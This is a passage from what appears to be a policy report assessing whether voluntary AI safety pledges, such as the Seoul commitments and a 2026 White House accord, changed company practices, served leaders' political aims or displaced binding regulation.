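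The synthetic control method compares a signer with a weighted average of several non-signers. Suppose that before a pledge, the signer tests each model for 3 weeks, while non-signer A tests for 2 weeks and non-signer B for 5. An average that gives A two-thirds of the weight and B one-third is also 3 weeks. If A later tests for 3 weeks and B for 6, the same average rises to 4. A signer that now tests for 6 weeks is therefore testing for 2 weeks longer than expected. The method works only if the average would have kept matching the signer without the pledge.

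Matching, a simpler method, pairs each signer with the most similar non-signer. Simmons and Hopkins used it in their reply to von Stein. But companies with similar records can still differ in ways the records don't show, such as how much their chief executives privately worry about safety.

Most of these methods need many cases or long records, and frontier AI has neither. Process tracing can work with a single case. The researcher reads documents and interviews the people involved, looking for evidence that would be unlikely if the pledge had made no difference. Process tracing is weakened by people's forgetting and by the reasons some have to exaggerate or play down a pledge's influence.

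*Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* used interviews to study a nonbinding code on recruiting health workers from abroad. Four years after countries adopted the code, most interviewees in four high-income countries said it had not directly led to any significant change in policy. An earlier round of interviews, eleven months after adoption, had similar results. The interviews could still have missed a subtler influence, since an official may absorb an idea from a code without remembering its source.

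### Did the Seoul pledge lead companies to publish frameworks?

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest part of the Seoul commitments to study, because it had a deadline (the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025) and anyone can see whether a company published something. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a public list.

| Company | Signed | First safety framework |
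|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | December 2023 |
| Google | May 2024 | 17 May 2024 |
| Naver | May 2024 | 17 June 2024 |
| Amazon, Cohere | May 2024 | February 2025 |
| xAI | May 2024 | Draft dated 20 February 2025, final version in August 2025 |
| G42, Meta, Microsoft | May 2024 | By March 2025 |
| IBM, Samsung | May 2024 | Related documents only, by March 2025 |
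| Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | May 2024 | None by December 2025 |
| Magic, Nvidia | By February 2025 | By March 2025 |
| 01.AI, Minimax | By February 2025 | None by December 2025 |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | Did not sign | None by December 2025 |

The count of twelve comes from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and the February dates for Amazon, Cohere and xAI come from the names of the files it links to. The list of signers without a framework is from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Stelling and colleagues add that Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed the pledge nor published a framework.

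The result depends heavily on how one classifies the four companies that signed late. The UK government added new names to its page on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, so these companies may not have been signers for much of the period.

| Comparison | Signers with a framework, May 2024 to March 2025 | Non-signers with a framework, same period | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
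| All 20 signers against Alibaba and DeepSeek | 3 of 20 (15%) to 12 of 20 (60%) | 0 of 2 to 0 of 2 | 45 points |
| The 16 original signers against the 6 other companies | 3 of 16 (19%) to 10 of 16 (63%) | 0 of 6 to 2 of 6 (33%) | 10 points |
| The 13 original signers that had no framework in May 2024 against the same 6 | 0 of 13 to 7 of 13 (54%) | 0 of 6 to 2 of 6 (33%) | 21 points |

The third comparison leaves out Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which could not publish a first framework after the summit because they already had one.

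These estimates are all imprecise. In the first comparison, the only evidence of an effect is that two non-signers published nothing. Of the 19 companies without a framework in May 2024, 10 still had none the following March. If signing made no difference and the two non-signers were effectively picked at random from the 19, the chance that both would be among those 10 is 10/19 × 9/18, or about 26%.

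### How the answer could change

The two non-signers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are both Chinese, and none of the three Chinese signers (Zhipu, 01.AI and Minimax) published a framework either. Comparing only Chinese companies gives an effect of zero. The 45-point gap could come from differences between China and other countries in what regulators and customers expect. Matching cannot estimate the effect for the other signers, because the table has no non-signers from outside China. A synthetic control also fails, because no average of two companies without frameworks can reproduce a group in which 15% already had one.

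The trend before the summit explains some of the increase, but probably not all of it. Three companies published frameworks in the eight months from September 2023 to May 2024. At that pace, about four more would have done so by March 2025, but nine did. However, new practices often spread faster once the leading companies have adopted them, so the pace may have increased even without the summit.

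Anticipation of the summit affects the starting share. If Google DeepMind published when it did because the summit was approaching, the original signers' starting share falls from 19% to 13%, and their gain rises from 44 points to 50. Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, said at the summit that safety guidelines would come out in June, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Lee Hae-jin "AI Safety Guidelines to be Released in June"*. NAVER's *AI Safety Framework* (2024) appeared 27 days after the company signed, so the company must have done much of the work already. If Naver counts as having had a framework from the start, the gain instead falls to 38 points.

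Companies also had a law to prepare for. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that, shortly before the Paris summit, a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI included a commitment to adopt a safety framework and make it available to the EU's AI Office. A company that expected to sign the code had a reason to write a framework regardless of what it had promised at Seoul. But the code was still a draft, and signing it would have meant giving the framework to regulators, not publishing it, so the code doesn't easily explain why so many companies had published one by March 2025.

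Later changes are much harder to attribute to Seoul. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) linked new and fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching legal deadlines in the US and Europe. Naver published the second version of its framework that month, and one of its team leaders told Edaily that the company had been refining the framework in line with global trends and "the domestic policy environment".

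The 10-point estimate could be too low because of spillover. Magic and Nvidia count as non-signers, but they may have written their frameworks because the Seoul pledge had made such documents normal, or because they were about to sign it. Pistillo reports that 17 Chinese developers made their own voluntary commitments, which included defining "safety risk baselines". If the Seoul pledge inspired those commitments, it may have influenced companies that never signed it, without leading them to publish the kind of framework METR counts.

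### What the deadline explains

The timing is better evidence than any of these group comparisons. At least three signers published a framework in the month of the deadline, and others had done so by March, but METR's December 2025 update still listed the same twelve companies. A general trend, or imitation of the leaders, would not by itself produce a burst around the Paris summit followed by nine months without a newcomer. The Seoul promise is the most likely reason that several companies published when they did.

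That is evidence that the pledge affected timing. A company that would have published in the summer of 2025 but hurried to finish by February published a few months early, and by the end of that summer it was in the same position as it would have been without the pledge. The lack of newcomers after March fits this explanation, but it would also fit if the pledge had persuaded every company open to persuasion. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know what companies had planned before they signed.

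Even a lasting increase in the number of frameworks may not have made any model safer. METR notes that IBM and Samsung published documents in response to the Seoul commitments, but IBM's document summarized practices it already had. Counting both companies would raise the share of original signers with published frameworks to 75%, even though there is no evidence that IBM changed its practices.

A stricter definition of success, based on the Seoul promise to hold back dangerous models, lowers the figure. In METR's March 2025 review, only six of the 16 original signers had frameworks with conditions for halting both development and deployment, and three of those six were the companies that had published frameworks before the summit. By this measure the gain was 19 percentage points, not 44. Days after the deadline, the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks AI companies' promises, found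 that most of the 16 companies had not fully kept the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

A list of published frameworks counts xAI's draft as a success, for example, but doesn't show that the final version left out the draft's specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that the company's Grok 4 model exceeded those thresholds in tests of hacking ability.

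### What 224 studies of treaties found

Researchers have been asking the same question about treaties for decades. Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues combined their results in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). Hoffman wrote in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 quantitative studies. Only about 82 gave enough detail for the team to pool their results, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

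Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security had no measurable effect on average, and a few may have done harm. The researchers also compared four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. Trade and finance treaties worked about equally well with or without enforcement.

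The team's published plan for the study, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already listed enforcement and the number of member countries among the comparisons to make, so the team did not choose to examine enforcement only after seeing the results. The finding fits Downs and colleagues' argument about enforcement, and it is a bad sign for AI pledges, which have no penalties.

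The synthesis is only limited evidence of what treaties cause, though. States choose which treaties carry penalties and may accept them mainly where they already intend to comply, so enforcement could correlate with success without causing it. Pooling studies does not remove this selection effect or any other bias in the original studies. The synthesis found the most harmful effects for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, but every UN member except the United States has joined that treaty, which leaves almost no comparison group. The stricter monitoring that Fariss identified could also have made the treaty look harmful.

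The team put different outcomes on a common scale by converting each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). This creates another difficulty, because a higher Z-statistic can mean a more certain result instead of a larger benefit. For example, an effect of 2 with a standard error of 1 has a Z-statistic of 2, but the same effect in a larger study with a standard error of 0.5 has a Z-statistic of 4.

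Failing to find an effect also doesn't show that there is none. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many of these treaties "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied". They say the world has more than 250,000 treaties, so the 53 in the analysis are about one in 5,000. This evidence doesn't fully support their advice that, outside trade and finance, treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort.

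Studies that measured a treaty's effect from signing found larger effects than those that measured it from ratification or entry into force, which seems to favor the defenders of pledges. Poirier suggested that the negotiations themselves, with their press coverage and meetings between officials and campaigners, may matter more than the law that follows. If so, an AI summit might have some of the same influence without a treaty. But governments may also sign when they are already about to change, as von Stein's study suggests, and the synthesis cannot distinguish between these explanations.

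### Records that would give a better answer

The most useful evidence about the Seoul pledge probably already exists inside the companies. A draft framework from April 2024, before the pledge, would suggest that a company planned to publish one anyway. An email from that autumn in which managers asked staff to finish before the Paris summit would suggest that the pledge at least changed the date. Minutes showing that executives delayed a model because of the framework would be stronger evidence, since they would connect the document to a decision about risk. Companies could show such dated records to an auditor without publishing them.

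For future pledges, somebody should record a baseline before anyone signs. It could include how many days each company tests a model, how many people do the testing, whether outsiders get access before release, and what the company already plans to change in the next year. The plans matter as much as the current figures, because a pledge to do what a company already planned may have added nothing. Non-signers would have to answer the same questions, and both groups would have to answer them again at fixed dates.

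Hosts could also assign signers different deadlines at random. If half had to publish in March and half in September, a difference between the two groups in June would be hard to attribute to a new law or a general trend. With only a few companies, the result would still be uncertain, and those with the later deadline might publish early. But the design would cost almost nothing and would make the pledge's effect somewhat easier to judge.

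No one has signed the Manchester Compact yet, so Britain can still collect a baseline for it. Before the text is final, Britain could ask governments which independent checks they already require and which incidents they already make companies disclose. The six companies in the White House accord have already signed, but the auditors they are due to hire by 31 December could reconstruct a baseline from documents that predate September 2026.

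## What leaders gain at home from hosting and signing

A leader who signs an AI pledge mainly for the credit has little reason to record a baseline or check later what changed. Critics suspect that many summit leaders sign for this reason. Political scientists have studied what politicians gain by announcing achievements and what they lose by breaking promises, and polls from around the time of the first two summits give some idea of how the hosts fared.

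### Why summits suit credit-claiming

In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), the American political scientist David Mayhew treated members of Congress as "single-minded seekers of re-election" (quoted in Bitzer, 2021). He expected them to advertise to make their names familiar, take positions that voters like, and engage in credit-claiming, which means trying to be seen as the cause of something voters want. In *Credit Claiming and Accountability for Legislative Effectiveness*, Simas, Kistner and colleagues (2025) quote his reasoning that people who believe a politician "can make pleasing things happen" will want to keep that politician in office.

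A claim of credit has to be believable. One of 535 members of Congress can seldom persuade anyone that he or she caused a national law, so members prefer to claim credit for a local bridge or research grant. A summit host can claim credit more believably because the host chose the subject and invited the guests. At the end of the Bletchley summit, Sunak listed four achievements that he believed would "tip the balance in favour of humanity" (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

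Leaders who only sign are closer to position-taking. They can hardly claim credit for a text that others drafted, but they can be seen to favor safe AI. Lecture notes on Mayhew from MIT OpenCourseWare describe position-taking as "often vague or consensual", which also fits the Bletchley Declaration.

The timetable also helps leaders. The host sets the date months ahead, so journalists come. Officials settle most of the wording beforehand, so a leader is unlikely to leave without an agreement. The results fall due later, when journalists have turned to other stories and the leader may be out of office. By February 2025, when the Seoul promises were due, Sunak had lost an election and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, had been impeached and suspended.

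Whether claiming credit works is less certain. Simas and colleagues compared what members of Congress wrote on social media and in email newsletters from 2009 to 2022 with their approval among constituents. In survey experiments, people who read a claim of credit thought better of the politician. Outside the experiments, members who claimed credit more often were no more popular, probably because only 1% to 5% of constituents followed them or subscribed to their newsletters. A summit reaches far more people through television. Simas and colleagues also suggest that such claims may be meant for interest groups, journalists and other politicians. Investors and foreign governments are similar audiences for a summit host.

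### What a broken promise costs

Audience costs are the support that leaders lose at home when they back down from a public commitment to other countries. The political scientist James Fearon developed the idea in 1994 to explain military threats. Defenders of AI pledges can use it to answer critics, because a leader who signs to win approval is taking a risk if voters punish broken promises.

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) tested the idea with experiments in opinion surveys. Some respondents read about a president who stayed out of a foreign conflict, and others about one who threatened to intervene and then did not. Respondents judged the president who made the empty threat more harshly under a wide range of conditions, and their disapproval grew with the level of escalation.

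Voluntary pledges can have a similar effect. Tingley and Tomz (2020), in *International commitments and domestic opinion*, asked American adults to imagine that the United States had either joined or refused to join the Paris climate agreement, which has no penalties. Respondents then chose whether to cut emissions by 25% at $32 a month per household, cut them by 10% at $10 a month, or do nothing.

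| What the government had pledged | Preferred the 25% cut to doing nothing | Preferred the 25% cut to the 10% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% | 36% |
| A 10% cut | 76% | 28% |
| A 25% cut | 78% | 65% |
| A 30% cut | 69% | 57% |

In an experiment, a pledge to cut emissions by 25% raised support for the more expensive policy from a minority to a majority. A pledge of 10% made people keener to do something but less keen to do more than the government had promised. If opinion on AI works the same way, a modest pledge could help a government pass a modest law but make it harder to win support for a strict one. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, though, because respondents who read about a pledge were also told which policies would violate it, and few voters get that information about a real pledge.

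In the experiments in *Do Pledges Bind?* (Casler, Clark and Zucker, 2024), Americans disapproved of a president who was missing the country's climate target, especially if other countries were meeting theirs. A candidate's position on the target was also among the best predictors of which hypothetical candidate people chose, although Republicans who disapproved of missing it did not choose differently. Casler and colleagues expect the penalty to be weaker when a pledge is imprecise.

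Evidence from real events is less favorable to the theory. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) reviewed international crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any case in which audience costs mattered much. Leaders nearly always kept their threats vague enough to back out of, and the public cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched the leader's words.

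Voters are poorly placed to enforce AI pledges because they cannot tell when a government has failed to collaborate "as appropriate", whereas they can compare an emissions figure with a target. Their best chance to punish a leader over an unmet AI commitment came in April 2024, when Politico reported that most leading companies had not given Britain the early access to models that Sunak had announced. His ratings were already so low for other reasons that nobody could tell whether the report hurt him.

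### Four hosts compared

| Host | Main announcements | What else the host wanted | Evidence of political gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak, Britain, 2023 | A declaration, a scientific report, joint testing, a permanent safety institute | British leadership on AI, and probably a legacy | Most people supported hosting, but his ratings hit a new low six weeks later |
| Yoon Suk Yeol, South Korea, 2024 | Company commitments and a declaration that added innovation and inclusion | A place among the top three AI powers | Approval of 24% in the week of the summit and 21% a week later |
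| Emmanuel Macron, France, 2025 | A statement, a fund, a coalition and €109 billion of private investment | An alternative to American and Chinese leadership | Investment and publicity; no poll that isolates the summit |
| Narendra Modi, India, 2026 | A declaration on wider access to AI | Standing as a leader of developing countries | More than 90 signers; no poll that isolates the summit |

Sunak took the largest gamble, since nobody had held such a summit before. Before the event, the Institute for Government (2023), a British think tank, called it a "bold and risky political move". Afterward, in the institute's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill (2023) judged that the summit had met its aims, "albeit narrow ones", and that two weeks earlier its results would have looked like the best anyone could expect. Gill was less impressed by Sunak's "oddly deferential" interview with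 Elon Musk, and thought the effort behind the event suggested that the prime minister was thinking about his legacy.

Gill's list of achievements included an agreement for developers "to submit their models to testing", but the published statement had only recognized the importance of working together on tests. So even an independent expert gave Sunak credit for more than the companies had accepted. By contrast, the Associated Press report *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* (Kinnard, 2023) described the achievements as "arguably modest".

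The public liked the idea of the summit, but it did not make them trust the government much more. PoliticsHome's *Public Supports AI Safety Summit* reported a Savanta poll of 2,060 people in which 76% thought it important that Britain host the event, but only 38% trusted the government to deal with the risks of AI and 51% did not. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that 14% were confident in the ability of British governments to regulate AI. Attitudes had hardly changed since May, the month before Sunak announced the summit, so five months of preparation and publicity had not reassured people. Both polls were published in the week of the summit, too early to show how people responded to its results.

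By mid-December, 21% of Britons had a favorable opinion of Sunak and 70% an unfavorable one, according to YouGov's *Sunak slips to worst ever favourability rating amid government Rwanda policy rows* (2023). His net rating was his lowest up to then and had fallen ten points since late November. The dispute over asylum policy mentioned in the headline is a more likely cause than the summit, which may still have helped him a little, but not enough to show in the ratings. Voters did care about the summit's subject in principle. The New Statesman cited a poll in which 71% wanted technology companies to put quality and safety before speed and only 12% preferred rapid innovation, but the magazine expected the cost of living to matter far more at the next election.

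Yoon wanted South Korea to rank third in AI behind the United States and China, but a draft AI law had failed to pass before the summit, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada (2024) thought this cast doubt on that goal. He could host a summit without a vote in the National Assembly, which the opposition controlled. Hosting also let him widen the agenda. CSIS quotes his opening speech on extending the discussion to innovation and inclusivity, a focus that suited a country hoping to sell AI as well as regulate it.

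Gallup Korea's polls allow a rough comparison of Yoon's approval before and after the summit. It was 24% on 10 May, according to Daum News' *Yoon's approval rating hits historic low following long-awaited press conference*. The Korea Times (2024) reported that it was 24% again in the week of the summit and 21% a week later, the lowest since he took office. With a margin of error of about 3.5 points, the three-point drop may be chance, but there was clearly no large boost. Respondents who disapproved mentioned the economy, foreign policy and his poor communication.

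That September his approval rose three points to 23%. The Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon's Approval Rating Slightly Rises to 23%* attributed the rise to a visit to the Czech Republic and progress on a nuclear power contract there. The rise is as uncertain as the earlier fall. Still, voters can more easily see what they gain from an export contract than from a declaration.

Macron paired the declaration with the €109 billion in investment, which he announced on television the evening before the summit opened and compared with Stargate, the American data center project. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025) describes the event as a successful fundraiser at which Macron presented a "third way" between the United States and China. Though critical of the summit, it credits France with the investment, when nearly all the money was private. France and the United Arab Emirates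 had agreed on the largest part, a data center campus worth up to €50 billion, four days before the summit opened. Macron could take credit for the total without showing how much of it the summit had brought in.

The evidence of gains at home is weakest for Modi. The posters of him around New Delhi were advertising in Mayhew's sense, and the number of signers supported India's claim to speak for countries without large AI companies of their own, but neither shows that Indian voters thought better of him.

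Of the four hosts, Mayhew's assumption about re-election fits only Sunak well, since he had to face voters by January 2025. South Korea's constitution limits presidents to one term, Macron could not run again in 2027, and India's next national election was not due until 2029. The other three leaders could still have been helping their parties, but prestige, investment and a place in history are more plausible rewards for them than votes. The summits are therefore easier to criticize as self-promotion than as electioneering.

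### Refusing to sign

Refusing to sign can please people at home as much as signing. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI and to support AI development based on free speech. President Trump repealed the order three weeks before the Paris summit. Signing a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI would have fit poorly with that record, so his government would have faced an audience cost for signing.

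The US government gave little formal explanation for not signing, so the best guide to its reasons is Vice President Vance's speech in Paris. Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry, and promised to keep American AI free of ideological bias and to protect American workers. He also objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. Much of this was not directly connected to the summit statement, but it would have been familiar to anyone who had followed the campaign.

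Britain's reasons were almost the opposite. It found the statement too unclear on global governance and too weak on national security. According to the RUSI commentary, this was a sign that Britain was willing to defend what Bletchley had started and use its safety expertise as a competitive advantage. Others suspected that Britain was following the United States, which the prime minister's office denied. Keir Starmer was due in Washington later that month, so he may have wanted to please Trump more than British voters.

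The British refusal was also easy. Starmer's party had promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models, but his government had not introduced a bill. Turning down a weak declaration let the government appear serious about security without passing anything stronger. There seems to be hardly any polling on what voters in either country thought of the refusals.

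### Does a political motive make a pledge empty?

Politicians also claim credit for real achievements, such as hospitals. Research on Congress suggests that these claims carry some information. Simas and colleagues expected them to be empty talk, but found that the members who claimed the most credit were also the most effective at moving bills toward becoming law. One possible reason is that rivals and journalists expose false claims, as President Biden did when he criticized Republicans for taking credit for spending they had voted against. Claims about AI summits face fewer such checks, because most participating governments signed the same text and share an interest in praising it.

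A summit that gives leaders good publicity can also get work done. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended Bletchley, argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that deadlines matter in bureaucracies, including those of large technology companies. A minister who has to speak at a summit wants something to announce, so officials who have been asking for a testing team may finally get one. Governments led by another party have kept funding Britain's institute even though they get little credit for Sunak's idea, which suggests that the institute was useful for more than his image.

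What leaders do after a summit is therefore better evidence than their motives. If they wanted only the announcement, they should make new promises at each summit and ignore the old ones, but if they also wanted results, their ministers should report what they did about the last set. Paris looked more like the first case, since its program left out the safety frameworks promised in Seoul. Yoon did better on a smaller point, launching a presidential committee on AI with the same top-three goal four months after his summit, according to the South Korean presidential office's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024). However, the launch was also another opportunity to claim credit.

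Progress reports have the same weakness if ministers write their own, because a government can list only the promises it kept and claim credit a second time. A report would be more informative if it started from a list that somebody else drew up at the previous summit, included the promises that failed, and showed how much each government spent between summits. The Swiss hosts could ask for such reports in 2027, and so could Burnham if governments sign his compact.

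## Whether voluntary pledges displace regulation

A voluntary pledge displaces binding regulation when it reduces demand for such regulation or makes it less likely. For example, a leader who has just announced a pledge may find it easier to put off a law. Critics consider displacement the worst effect of voluntary commitments, because a pledge that changes nothing does little damage unless it takes the place of something stronger.

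### How a pledge can head off a law

John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett set out an economic account of displacement in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, people who want a law must inform themselves, organize and lobby for it. If companies restrain themselves enough first, a law would add too little to justify the effort, and no campaign begins.

Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to the public, and campaigning for it would cost $30 million and be sure to succeed. If companies do nothing, the public gains $70 million by campaigning. Companies can prevent a campaign by voluntarily providing more than $70 million in benefits, because the law would then add less than the $30 million cost of campaigning. The cases below compare an offer that is really worth $75 million with a pledge that people think is worth $75 million but is really worth $20 million.

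| | Law won by a campaign | Pledge that companies keep | Pledge worth less than it seems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the public | $100 million | $75 million | $20 million |
| Cost of campaigning | $30 million | None | None |
| Public's net gain | $70 million | $75 million | $20 million |
| Companies' costs | $90 million | $60 million | $15 million |

If companies keep the pledge, the public gets a weaker rule than the law would have set but still gains $5 million, because neither side has to pay for a political fight over the law. Companies save $30 million. Maxwell and colleagues identified the conditions under which both sides gain this way. They also found that American companies cut their toxic releases more where conservation groups had more members, which suggests that the threat of regulation contributed to the cuts.

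The public loses when it overrates the pledge. In the last column, people don't campaign because they believe they already have most of what they wanted, and they end up $50 million worse off than if they had campaigned. This is a danger with AI, since Wang and colleagues could find public evidence for only about half of what the White House signers promised in 2023. Companies can also drop a pledge after the campaign has ended, and the campaigners would then have to organize again.

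By the same reasoning, a pledge should do less to stop groups that have already organized, because they have done much of the work of campaigning. It matters most for people who have not yet decided whether to get involved.

### What experiments found

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether modest voluntary programs reduce demand for stricter rules. In experiments on environmental policy, they told voters, activists and government officials about voluntary programs that companies had adopted, then measured how much regulation the participants wanted. Audubon, an American bird conservation group, helped them reach the activists.

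Relatively modest voluntary programs made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The response of activists and officials is striking, since they know more about policy than voters and should be harder to reassure. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. In an earlier working paper, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) had observed it only when nearly all companies joined, so it is less certain that a partial pledge displaces regulation.

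In two studies, Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that when companies announce they have adopted a practice, such as selling cage-free eggs, this can instead increase support for a law requiring everyone to adopt it, though the effect depended on people's politics. People might think the companies have solved the problem, or they might notice the problem for the first time.

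The two findings may be compatible. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what companies were already doing, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that would go much further. A pledge could make a law that matches current practice seem reasonable and a much stricter law seem unnecessary. Tingley and Tomz found this pattern with climate targets.

If AI follows the same pattern, a pledge to hire auditors should help a bill that requires audits and hurt a bill that lets the government block a release. But nobody seems to have run the experiment on AI. Survey respondents have also just read a description of the hypothetical program they are asked about, whereas most voters have probably never read an AI pledge.

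### The White House accord

The American government took two voluntary approaches in 2026. The first began on 2 June, when President Trump ordered officials to design a review framework. The White House showed the framework to companies in August but declined to publish it. Nolan (2026) reconstructed some of its terms in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. A company can volunteer a model for up to 30 days of government review before release, and its own staff may have only limited access to the model during that time. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers. It seems to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese models that most worry American officials.

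Secrecy can displace law even if it reassures no one, because legislators cannot build on rules they have not seen. In a letter to Trump on 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked him to publish the framework, partly so that Congress could use it when writing its own rules. Another 27 groups signed, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right.

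The second track led to the Joint Commitment of 29 September, after a summer of hacking incidents involving the signers' models. The commitment starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Its four layers are the company's own monitoring (for cyber, biological and chemical risks), an internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. It does not provide for government review.

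Mascellino reported that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The participants disagreed about whether the accord was enough. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed with Mark Zuckerberg that it was only "a start". Trump compared it to a constitution. When asked why people should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Basu took this to mean that Sacks thought nothing more was needed.

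Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies could still decide the scope of their own oversight. Three months earlier, Cofone (2026) had warned in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that AI providers were increasingly writing the standards for judging their own systems. This could weaken regulation even if Congress acts, because a law that requires companies to pass an audit adds little if they wrote the standard that the auditor applies.

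*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, was more favorable. It called the accord a positive step in many ways and a path toward a standard for self-regulation, but said it leaves other questions open. Part of the disagreement with Wheeler is about law in general, since anyone who expects a federal AI law to be clumsy or to favor the largest companies may be glad if a pledge takes its place.

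### Did the accord take the place of a law?

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

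Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked the bill. Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The defeat is therefore weak evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill.

The timing looks like displacement, but most of the order of events counts against it.

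| Date in 2026 | Voluntary commitments | Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump orders a voluntary review process | – |
| 4 August | Companies see the unpublished framework | – |
| Mid-September | – | Senate blocks a bill for an AI emergency shutoff; senators discuss a duty of care for developers |
| 29 September, early morning | – | Cruz and a leading Democrat say their talks have stalled |
| 29 September, daytime | Trump and six companies sign the accord | Cruz blocks Warner's bill before the White House releases the accord |
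| Early December | White House sets deadlines for audits | Three major proposals, none of them law |

By mid-September, a vote before the midterm elections seemed unlikely. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before then as essentially gone. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed three measures that senators did not expect to advance: Kennedy's bill, a ban on superintelligence sought by Bernie Sanders, and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. Kennedy then tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent and failed, as The Express Tribune (2026) reported in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*.

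The most serious effort was a negotiation between Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would have imposed a duty of care, requiring developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and overridden state AI laws. Hours before the White House meeting, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was no agreement between the parties and that the committee could not take up a bill until after the election.

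The accord cannot have caused the standstill, because the standstill began first. The voluntary review process is a more plausible cause, as it had been under way since June and some senators may have decided to wait for it. But Cruz gave other reasons for blocking Warner's bill. He said it would give the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to deal with the growing number of state laws, and he described AI as a race with China.

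The best evidence for displacement is how Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, responded when reporters asked him about legislation after the White House meeting. He promised "steady hands at the wheel" but no bill, and used the industry's statement of principles and its layers of review as a reason to wait. Senator Thom Tillis, another Republican, saw the pledge as a starting point for rules. He hoped the companies would work out which rules they could live with and that some form of certification would follow, perhaps guiding state legislatures.

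Competition with China explains some of the resistance. Trump rejected cooperation with China on AI safety even after a summit with Xi Jinping had made progress, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A president who refuses to slow down with China is unlikely to want American companies to slow down alone. But fear of China does not always lead people to oppose rules. In an op-ed published the day of the signing, Hawley argued for mandatory testing on national security grounds.

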